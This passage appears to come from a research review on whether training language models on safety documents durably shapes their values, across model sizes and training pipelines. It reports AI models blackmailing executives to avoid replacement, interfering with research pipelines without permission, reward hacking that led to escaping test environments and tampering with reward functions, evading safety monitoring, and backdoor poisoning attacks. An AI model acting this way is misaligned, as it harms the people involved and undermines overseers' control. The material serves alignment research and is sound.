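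Nearly every result comes from a single training run, but the control versions give some idea of how much chance could matter. The four 27-billion-parameter controls were trained on no Charter documents and differed only in how much ordinary text they were trained on, yet they followed the Charter between 26% and 43% of the time. Differences of 10 points between sizes could therefore be due to chance. The difference between the 4-billion-parameter model and the others is much larger.

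The smallest model did learn something from the documents. Before fine-tuning on the task, training on 50 million tokens of Charter documents reduced its unreadable answers from 94% to 46%, and the same amount of Coin documents reduced them to 31%. But its choices hardly depended on which documents it was trained on. The 12-billion-parameter model's choices already depended on the documents at this stage. With Charter documents, it chose the Charter's crew 38% of the time and the cheapest crew 17%. With Coin documents, it chose the Charter's crew 24% of the time and the cheapest crew 37%.

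The smallest model also needed more examples to learn a motive. When 164 of the 8,192 training examples were conflicts resolved in the Charter's favour, the share of conflicts in which the 12-billion-parameter control followed the Charter rose from 22% to 65%, while the 4-billion-parameter control's share rose only from 9% to 11%. The smaller control learned the motive only when all the training examples were of this kind. The threshold may therefore depend less on documents than on how well a model learns a preference from sparse evidence.

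Baines and colleagues say midtraining did not affect the smallest model's behaviour at any dose, but one of their results conflicts with this. After training on both 50 million tokens of Charter documents and the 164 Charter examples, the model followed the Charter 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the control. The documents seem to have had an effect that only appeared when the examples also favoured the Charter. If so, the threshold is less sharp than it appears in the main test. Quizzing the small model on the Charter's clauses, as the researchers did with GLM, would help show whether it had failed to learn the rules or had learned them without applying them.

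### Two values from the same cheese

The minimum size probably also depends on what the documents are meant to teach. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found an effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They wrote two Model Specs (essentially constitutions) that justify the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec bases these preferences on valuing affordability, and the other on valuing what is American.

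Li and colleagues midtrained two copies of the model, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. One copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the other came to favour pro-American positions on politics and culture. Midtraining on the documents without fine-tuning on the cheese conversations had a smaller effect. They trained each version four times, so the results are unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

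The result may not carry over reliably to other models. Documents about American values could make a model more pro-American whatever it learned about cheese. To separate this from a change in how the model interprets the cheese conversations, Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

*T*(documents and cheese) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither),

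where *T* is the measured strength of the value. The sum is zero if the documents have the same effect with and without the cheese conversations. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model scored 0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability. This was an approximate replication with one run per model, so some of the scatter is probably noise. Even so, it seems that documents can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not dependably.

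### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates

Developers can't demonstrate every situation an assistant will meet, so documents would be most useful if they taught rules that the fine-tuning examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on 8,192 examples that all resolved conflicts as the Charter requires, but in which two of its seven clauses, the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break on deferrals, never decided the outcome. On the five demonstrated clauses, the documents made no difference, because the control versions learned those from the examples alone. On the other two, 190 million tokens of Charter documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. These are log-odds shifts of 1.6 and 0.5, so GLM, the larger model, was better at applying the documents to new cases, although this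 again compares single runs from two families.

About half of the Charter documents work through a specific case. These are close to being fine-tuning examples, so the researchers replaced the ones about the two undemonstrated clauses with documents that only describe the practice. They report that this reduced the uplift "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for the Gemma model. If those numbers are the fractions of the uplift that remained, it fell from 34 points to 25 for GLM and from 11 to 4 for Gemma. If they are the fractions lost, it fell to 9 points for GLM and 7 for Gemma. The larger model, GLM, depended less on worked cases under the first reading but more under the second, so the figures can't be used as evidence about the effect of size.

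A separate test on the 12-billion-parameter model gave a clearer result. The model followed the Charter in 65% of conflicts after training on 50 million tokens of ordinary Charter documents, and in 37% when descriptions replaced all the worked cases. The control followed it in 22%, so descriptions alone produced about a third of the effect in percentage points. The same change made almost no difference to the Coin-trained model, which chose the cheapest crew 79% of the time instead of 81%. "Hire the cheapest" is a much simpler rule to apply from a description, and the control already chose the cheapest crew 69% of the time.

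The researchers also invented a programming language, Python 4. This experiment separates the effect of the amount of document training from the effect of model size better than the dispatcher task does. Documents described eight measurable rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. The undemonstrated rules included writing large numbers with underscores and using capital letters for AND and OR. In one set of models, every size trained on 40 million tokens of documents. In another, the amount was proportional to the model's size, from 22 million tokens for the smallest to 200 million for the largest. The table shows how often the models used the undemonstrated rules when a problem called for one. Models trained on no Python 4 documents almost never used them.

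| Dose | Fine-tuning examples | 12 billion | 31 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | None | 48% | 60% | 75% |
| In proportion to size | 1,024 | 9% | 24% | 50% |
| Same for all | None | 39% | 49% | 41% |
| Same for all | 1,024 | 8% | 26% | 11% |

Larger models used the rules more and kept more of them after fine-tuning when the number of documents grew with model size, but the largest model did little better than the smallest when that number was fixed. Most of the apparent effect of size in the first two rows could therefore be due to the extra documents. A developer who tested a fixed collection of safety documents on a small model should not assume it will work as well on a model ten times larger.

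The fine-tuning examples did not contradict the four rules they left out, but the models mostly stopped using those rules. Perhaps a model trained on hundreds of Python 4 programs without a rule learns that Python 4 programs don't use it. The effect was easy to miss because the models got better at general Python 4 coding problems, which they solved without the missing rules.

### More documents, and a larger model

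More midtraining data does not always help. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes an attempt to confine bad behaviour to a "quarantine" mode, marked by a newly invented token. The researchers midtrained models on documents about AI systems that may misbehave in this mode and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the models to give harmful advice in that mode and tested them outside it. In the 120-billion-parameter model, one mixture of these documents cut the misalignment rate from 41% to 17% on tests unlike the fine-tuning data.

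The researchers trained nine versions of this model with doses from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. On the same kind of test, the misalignment rate was lowest at 300 million tokens, at 19%, and rose to 26% at the largest dose. The rate of harmful advice rose from 26% to 38%. The researchers suggest that models have trouble learning conditions and negations from documents, so beyond some dose the descriptions of misbehaviour influence the model more than the statement that it belongs only in quarantine.

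At 550 billion parameters, the largest size in any of these experiments, the same recipe reduced misalignment on the unfamiliar tests but had little effect on harmful advice. Documents in which the special mode had nothing to do with unsafe behaviour worked about as well, which was not true at 120 billion parameters. Part of the effect in the larger model may therefore have come from having a special mode at all, and not from what the documents describe. These results don't support the idea that the content of documents matters more as models grow, but they are only weak evidence against it because the researchers tuned the recipe on the smaller model.

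### What heavier post-training leaves for documents to do

Li and colleagues also tested a more realistic kind of misbehaviour. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Their documents discuss a spec on self-preservation. The spec explains, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning used short conversations that were in line with the spec and involved no tools or emails.

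| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor spec fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The two models have the same number of parameters, but Qwen3 is newer and gained much more from the fine-tuning alone. This left less room for improvement from the documents, which added a shift of 2.9 in log-odds on Qwen2.5 and 0.8 on Qwen3. The evidence is weak because the models differ in many ways, but it suggests that a model that generalizes better from its post-training may gain less from documents.

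The amount of fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same misalignment rate as without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they did. At the highest volumes, Qwen3 fine-tuned on examples with reasoning did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions had misalignment rates close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference. Li and colleagues say that midtraining might not keep its advantage under very large amounts of reasoning-based post-training, which is how developers now train their most capable models.

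Explaining the values behind the rules also helped. When the spec only listed five rules, some models reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time. Adding many detailed subrules reduced the rate to 12%, while adding an equally long explanation of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

All of this fine-tuning used imitation, but Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the dispatcher task. They used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and rewarded it for correct answers to the ambiguous cases. After imitation training, the version with Charter documents followed the Charter at least 20 percentage points more often than the control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both versions mostly chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the version with Charter documents had a moderate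 advantage at first, but it shrank slightly during training.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of the model's existing tendencies earn a reward. After training on the Charter documents, but before any training on the task, this model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's crew (32% of the time versus 26%). In the ambiguous cases, the answer earns the same reward whichever motive leads to it, so the training would not correct that tendency. A developer who relied on documents to set a model's motives would want to check that the model had the right tendency before starting reinforcement learning.

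### A few contrary examples

Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) with conflicts resolved in favour of the cheapest crew, and the Charter-trained GLM's rate of following the Charter fell to 13%. Contrary examples had less effect on the Coin-trained version, whose rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

However, the same examples also changed the control versions, which had no motive from midtraining for the examples to remove. To see how much of the documents' effect remained, we have to compare models trained on the same contrary examples.

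| Model and documents | Made the documents' choice, control → midtrained | Shift in log-odds | The shift without contrary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12 billion, Charter, 50 million tokens | 8% → 9% | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 27 billion, Charter, 190 million tokens | 10% → 5% | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| GLM, Charter, 190 million tokens | 5% → 13% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| GLM, Coin, 190 million tokens | 9% → 46% | 2.2 | 2.2 |

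In the Gemma models, the contrary examples eliminated the effect of the Charter documents. In GLM, part of that effect remained, and the effect of the Coin documents was as large in log-odds as before. So the examples stopped GLM from usually making the documents' choice, but did not erase what it had learned. This could mean that sufficiently large models resist contrary examples. It could also be specific to GLM, or due to chance, since each figure comes from one run and around a tenth of the answers behind the last row were unreadable. Increasing the Charter documents to 1 billion tokens only raised the rate at which GLM followed the Charter from 13% to 17%.

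Larger models may also learn more from the contrary examples. The 164 examples favouring the cheapest crew shifted the controls by 1.2 in log-odds at 12 billion parameters, by 1.7 to 1.9 at 27 billion and by 2.4 in GLM. But the effect of examples favouring the Charter did not grow with model size, so the evidence is at most suggestive.

The loss of the motive was hard to detect by talking to the model. The two Charter-trained versions of GLM, with and without the contrary examples, scored about the same on a quiz about the Charter and were equally likely to recite its rules and to say that rules should come before profit. But as the price of the Charter's crew rose, the version trained without the contrary examples kept choosing that crew, while the other chose it less and less often.

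The 164 examples had so much influence partly because the other 98% didn't distinguish between the two motives. Developers' fine-tuning data would more often resemble the data in the email experiment, where most examples support the spec. Baines and colleagues repeated that experiment with some examples inverted. With 2% inverted, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents kept more than half of their effect in log-odds, but 98% of the examples still supported the spec. With 20% inverted, the midtrained Qwen2.5 was back at 67%, the rate of the original model. Qwen3 did not return to its original rate until 80% of the examples were inverted.

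These two models have the same number of parameters, so something other than size made one of them far more resistant. Across the dispatcher experiments, a model clearly had to be larger than 4 billion parameters to take up a motive from documents when the fine-tuning was ambiguous. Above that size, it is less clear that larger models keep the motive better when later training contradicts it.

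## What OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own training pipelines

Most midtraining experiments involve far less reinforcement learning than commercial assistants go through. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained their own models on safety documents and checked how much of the effect survived reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that little of it remained on tests that differed from the documents, while Anthropic found that the benefit lasted. Nearly everything else about the experiments differed too, so the results don't show whether model capability explains the difference.

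### OpenAI's three models

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) by Tice and colleagues in which an AI system takes the aligned option. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI system takes the misaligned option, and a third copy on neither set. One of the aligned documents is a film plot about an AI monitor in a data center that reviews another system's code and decides to be open about what it finds. One of the misaligned documents is a news feature about a monitor that notices a security flaw and keeps quiet about it.

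All three copies then went through the same reasoning training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. It included no safety training, because that could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The copies ended up about equally good at difficult science questions and competitive programming, so the documents did not noticeably affect their general abilities.

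The researchers gave the models three groups of tests, each less like the documents than the one before. The models reasoned before answering in all three.

| Tests | Aligned compared with misaligned documents | Documents compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions from Tice and colleagues | Aligned documents better | Aligned documents better, misaligned documents worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, with one exception in each direction | Both sets as good or better on every test |
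| Agentic tests, in which the model acts with tools | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average |

The first row shows that some of what a model learns from documents can survive reasoning training. The gap between the copies was smaller than the one Tice and colleagues found, and smaller again on the textbook questions, which are slightly further from the documents. But all three copies chose the aligned option much more often than Tice and colleagues' models did, so there were fewer percentage points to gain. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents produced a shift of 2.1 in log-odds, which would take a model from 5% misaligned to about 0.6%, a drop of less than 5 points. The smaller gap in points is therefore not good evidence that the documents influenced the larger model less.

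The results of the chat tests are more puzzling. These tests included measures of compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, and willingness to remove safety checks that slow a system down. On most of them, it made little difference whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well or badly. The copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term well-being, while the copy trained on documents about aligned AI did better on a blackmail scenario. Both copies did substantially better on these two tests than the copy trained on none of these documents.

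The results with misaligned documents make it doubtful that stories about good AI systems are what improve behaviour, at least on the well-being benchmark. OpenAI might have concluded that they improve behaviour on both tests if it had compared only the aligned documents with no documents. It suggests that either kind of document makes alignment more salient to the model, which helps it learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning. It is a little hard to see how this would work when the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers to technical problems, although scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during that training.

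Another possible explanation is that documents about AI safety make a model better at recognizing that it is being tested, which OpenAI did not control for. The extra training could also have helped regardless of its subject, since the third copy got no substitute text. Baines and colleagues also cite evidence that models have trouble with negations. This might explain why a document about an AI system that declines to deceive people has much the same effect as one about a system that deceives them, but not why both would help.

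On the agentic tests, even the benefit of having any documents at all disappeared. Averaged over two groups of tests, the three copies did not differ significantly. The first group tested for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The aligned documents gave the best results on tests of collusion between AI agents and of falsifying logs, but the worst on a test of checking long documents. The second group consisted of coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating.

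### Anthropic's constitution documents and stories

Anthropic's work began after its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in the email-agent scenario. In one version, the model learns that the executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in up to 96% of runs in some versions of the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to gaps in safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chat and hardly covered agents with tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model acted the way pretraining had taught it to expect AI characters to act.

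Some evidence for this comes from a related scenario about sabotaging research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably less when the AI system was named Claude than when it had another name. The other names presumably moved the model further from the character that its safety training had shaped. If pretraining supplies the behavior the model falls back on, then training it on documents should be a good way to change that behavior.

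Kutasov and colleagues wrote two kinds of documents with Claude's help. Some are blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discuss Claude's constitution. Others are stories about AI systems that live by the constitution. Many of the stories involve only ordinary difficult conversations and narrate what the AI character thinks and feels as it sets a boundary or deals with criticism. None of them targets the blackmail scenario. The researchers trained a base model on the documents and then on a small, general set of chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation.

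The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, a shift of 2.1 in log-odds. Tice and colleagues measured a shift about as large on questions that closely matched their documents. Even 14 million tokens of stories reduced misbehaviour significantly. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to other documents cut the rates of blackmail and related misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a corpus of more than 300 million tokens, the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at the largest size tested, 350 million tokens.

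A model might learn to recite a constitution without following it, as some of the models trained on the trading charter did. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less and to give answers to open-ended questions that fit it better. This is reassuring, but the models had trained on different numbers of documents, so more training could have improved all three scores separately. The models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that they had not fully adopted the character they had read about. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered the two versions differently.

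To see whether the improvement would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, the smaller of the two classes they used:

- a baseline, fine-tuned on general chat and agentic data with only a little safety data;
- one trained on constitution documents and then on the same general data;
- one trained on constitution documents and then on high-quality examples of avoiding harm;
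- one trained on constitution documents and then on answers about its own values.

They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that started out more aligned stayed more aligned throughout, both on the misalignment scenarios and in a broader automated audit. The first two versions differ only in whether their training included the documents, so comparing them gives the cleanest evidence of the documents' effect. The baseline got the same reinforcement learning, so that training alone can't explain the difference.

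This experiment had no equivalent of OpenAI's misaligned documents, however, so some of the fall from 65% to 19% could come from training on a lot of text about AI ethics, regardless of how the AI systems in it behave. The results varied with the documents' style and with the addition of stories, so the content probably matters to some extent. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the stories need to show psychological health, or whether any stories about kind AI systems would do.

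### Where the two designs differ

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the reinforcement learning test | About the size of o4-mini | Haiku-class |
| Content of documents | AI systems making a good or bad choice in a dangerous situation | Discussion of Claude's constitution, and stories about AI characters who follow it |
| Dose | About 340 million tokens | Up to about 350 million tokens across the document experiments |
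| Comparison | Opposite documents, and no documents | No documents |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, coding and reasoning questions | Harmlessness tasks |
| Other safety training | None | A little in the baseline, more in two of the versions with documents |
| Main tests | Two-option questions, chat, covert actions, impossible coding tasks | Blackmail and similar scenarios, questions about the constitution, an automated audit |

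Neither company varied the size of the model while holding the rest of the procedure fixed. Kutasov and colleagues used both Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models, but mostly for different experiments. The companies have not published parameter counts, so it isn't clear which of the two models in the reinforcement learning tests was larger. Even if it were, two results from different pipelines couldn't establish a trend with capability, and other differences between the pipelines could easily have produced the disagreement.

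The amount of data is the least promising explanation, because the amounts were nearly the same. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few for its model. But Anthropic saw an effect with far less data, so if the amount matters here, it is probably because one set of documents has a larger effect per token.

The content of the documents could well matter. Kutasov and colleagues have evidence that explaining good behaviour works better than demonstrating it, although their evidence comes from chat transcripts rather than documents. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant, in a situation much like the test, does not take the unethical option. This lowered the model's average misalignment rate on three scenarios from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to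 about 3%. In log-odds, these are drops of 0.5 and 2.2 from the original rate.

The researchers got a similar improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user, not the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19%, compared with about 1% when they included it.

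OpenAI's documents, like Anthropic's, teach reasons as well as actions, so the difference between them is more one of degree. An OpenAI document justifies a single choice by explaining why the AI system avoided the alternative, while Anthropic's large collection of texts about one constitution describes a character who would make many choices consistently. Anthropic's documents also often say that this character is Claude, the assistant the model will become. OpenAI's documents describe hundreds of unrelated AI systems, which gives a model less reason to identify with any of them.

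The kind of reinforcement learning may matter as much. Rewarding a model for harmlessness reinforces the behavior of the character in Anthropic's documents, while rewarding it only for correct code reinforces honesty and restraint only where they help it solve problems. The effects of the same documents might therefore last through Anthropic's training but fade during OpenAI's, even if the models were identical beforehand.

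Another OpenAI experiment shows how training for capabilities can change the way a model uses documents. OpenAI trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents about a conflict between an automatic grader and another authority. In one copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop in code and European law requires another. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The measure is

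grader gap = rate(grader prefers *f*, law forbids *f*) − rate(grader forbids *f*, law prefers *f*),

where the rate is how often a copy's code uses feature *f*. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 40%, for example, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers repeated this with checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, a larger reasoning model, that focused on capabilities. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. So the documents could still influence a model after a lot of this training, but it gave more weight to what they taught about getting a high score and less to what they taught about rules.

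Flawed tasks can push a model further in that direction. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if the training tasks encourage it. One of OpenAI's two groups of agentic tests covered cheating on coding problems, so a null result there does not contradict Anthropic's claims.

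Safety data in reinforcement learning can also have a large effect without any documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training for traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary run at OpenAI. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning without the trait training. Training for good behaviour only in conversations about health also reduced deception and cheating in other settings. OpenAI's aligned documents might therefore have helped more if some safety training had followed them. Good safety training might also have made the documents largely unnecessary, as extensive fine-tuning with written reasoning did for Qwen3 in the email-agent experiments.

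Lastly, the companies mostly measured different things. The main exception is the blackmail scenario, which both used, though OpenAI adapted it slightly. Their results on it broadly agree: models trained on documents about aligned AI did better than models trained without them. In OpenAI's experiment, they also did better than the model trained on misaligned documents. If OpenAI had run only this test and Anthropic only impossible coding tasks, their results might have seemed to disagree in the opposite direction.

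### Evidence from later models

Kutasov and colleagues write that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. They have applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements. They think the methods may become less effective as models become more capable, but they had not observed this by May 2026.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations similar to the test, and later models had not only the documents but also better chat data and more varied reinforcement learning. Anthropic has not released matching models without the documents, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement the documents caused. And once the blackmail rate is zero with an intervention, the test can't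 show whether the intervention is getting stronger or weaker.

Harder scenarios still produce misbehaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put each model in charge of a research pipeline at an AI company that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. In 20 runs each, Claude Opus 4.5 interfered without permission 8 times, Opus 4.6 13 times, Opus 4.7 twice and Opus 4.8 5 times. Each time, the model told the team what it had done, which is much less worrying than secret sabotage. The rates don't rise or fall steadily from one release to the next, and they are a poor basis for ranking the models because the researchers had adjusted the scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5.

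Both companies' safety reports compare finished models. In June 2026, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 roughly comparable to the less capable Opus 4.8 in its alignment tests. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic computer environments. These results count against the idea that more capable models inevitably behave worse. But each new model differs from the last in many other ways, so the comparisons don't show whether safety documents have more or less effect on more capable models.

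OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has been more pessimistic about this kind of intervention. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes two main approaches to alignment training. One rewards good behaviour during reinforcement learning, and the other uses what the model can generalize from pretraining data, for instance by adding datasets designed to make it more aligned. He thinks the second approach is not robust to further optimization, because a model trained hard enough to achieve difficult goals can keep producing thoughts that sound aligned but justify whatever achieves the goal. He suggests that recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model were probably an example.

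Anthropic had disclosed incidents of this kind in July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests after being told they were in a simulation. Three days after Pachocki's essay, Anthropic published a detailed assessment, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. When researchers edited the record to make those signs more obvious, the model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

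This resembles what Pachocki describes, but the evidence about its cause is mixed. If optimization for hard goals were gradually corrupting the model's reasoning, biased reasoning should become more common during reinforcement learning. Anthropic found examples of it in the training records, but no increase as training went on. Biased reasoning also became less common across Claude releases. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, which may explain part of this improvement. This finding partly supports Pachocki's concern about relying on pretraining data alone, though Anthropic did not test how the same models would have behaved with different documents.

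## How firmly larger models absorb and keep training data

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic varied model size while holding other factors fixed. Other researchers have, but to find out how easily fine-tuning undoes safety training, how many malicious documents it takes to corrupt a model, or how broadly a narrow bad behavior generalizes. These studies bear only indirectly on safety documents, but some cover a much wider range of model sizes.

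### Springing back towards pretraining

Tice and colleagues expect the influence of pretraining to grow with model size and the amount of data. They trained models of only one size, so they base this expectation on *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). That paper argues that language models are elastic, meaning that a little further training after fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

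They derive this from a theory that treats training as data compression. When a model trained on two datasets is then trained on a small third one, its fit to each of the original two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that original dataset's size. If a model saw 1,000 times as much pretraining text as fine-tuning text, its fit to the fine-tuning text would worsen about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

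This doesn't automatically favour putting safety documents in pretraining. What a model learns from them should be as hard to undo as the rest of pretraining if they count as part of the whole corpus, but fairly easy to undo if they count as a separate, smaller dataset. The aligned documents that Tice and colleagues used came to about 5.5 billion tokens, not much more than the 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning that followed.

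To test whether fine-tuned models tend to return towards their pretrained state, Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model at successive points during fine-tuning and had each copy answer new prompts. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. The loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when later copies were trained on earlier copies' answers. However, the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier copies may have given more predictable ones. The average difference in loss was also no larger for the bigger model, at 0.024 for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.022 for the one with 13 billion.

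The evidence about size comes from a second experiment, on what they call rebound. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, or in another version positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the trained behaviour faster at first and then changed more slowly. They compared copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the later copies showed the same pattern as the larger Qwen models.

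Ji and colleagues interpret the fast fall as a return towards the model's pretrained behaviour, and the slower change as a sign that it is nearly there. But the contrary examples in this experiment push the model in the same direction as the supposed pull towards pretraining, so larger models might fall faster just because they learn more from each example. The models that had trained on more safe answers also ended up less safe than those that had trained on fewer. A pull towards a common starting point should make such models more similar, but it doesn't obviously explain why their order reversed.

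Ji and colleagues did not vary what the models learned in pretraining, which would be necessary to separate these explanations. They also leave a quantitative study of model size to future work. Their paper gives Tice and colleagues a good reason to test whether safety documents have more effect in larger models, but little evidence that they do.

### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured uptake more directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger.

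The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with three runs for each combination of settings. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The table applies these results to models trained for the compute-optimal length of about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
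|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The attack worked with the same number of poisoned examples at every model size, even though their share of the training text fell by a factor of 22 from the smallest model to the largest. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar result. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

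If safety documents worked like this, developers could make them a smaller share of the training data for larger models. There would also be more reason to suspect that Minder and colleagues saw a larger effect in their larger model partly because it trained on more reflections.

Souly and colleagues' result is compatible with what Gu and colleagues found for rare facts, although the threshold Gu and colleagues describe is a frequency rather than a number. In their experiments, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. Compute-optimal training also gives that model ten times as much text, so the total number of appearances needed falls to about 0.7 times what it was. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, that number would fall by a little over a third. Souly and colleagues could not have detected this, because they tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents. But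 the agreement may be partly luck, because their attack did not seem to depend on frequency. It worked about equally well when they halved and doubled the clean text for their two smaller sizes, which changed the poisoned documents' share of the training data fourfold.

### Why a trigger is easier to learn than a disposition

The trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so ordinary text doesn't contradict the poisoned documents, however much of it there is. But safety documents compete with other text about AI, and if the corpus grows twentyfold while the number of safety documents stays the same, they compete with about twenty times as much of it.

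A disposition also has to apply across very different-looking situations, while a backdoor needs only one association between a phrase and a simple response. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent in particular contexts, would need more documents. The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues used roughly 13,000 times as much aligned text, but they didn't look for the smallest amount that would work.

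The number of documents needed is therefore most plausibly near-constant across model sizes when the safety data is about something new. For example, no other text describes the invented programming language in the midtraining experiments. With the same number of documents, the largest model used the language's undemonstrated rules about as often as the smallest. Interventions that attach good behaviour to a special marker might also work this way, if the behaviour is simple enough.

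A model that learns a behaviour from few documents may not keep it. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed poisoned and clean documents. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

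### Whether bad training spreads further in larger models

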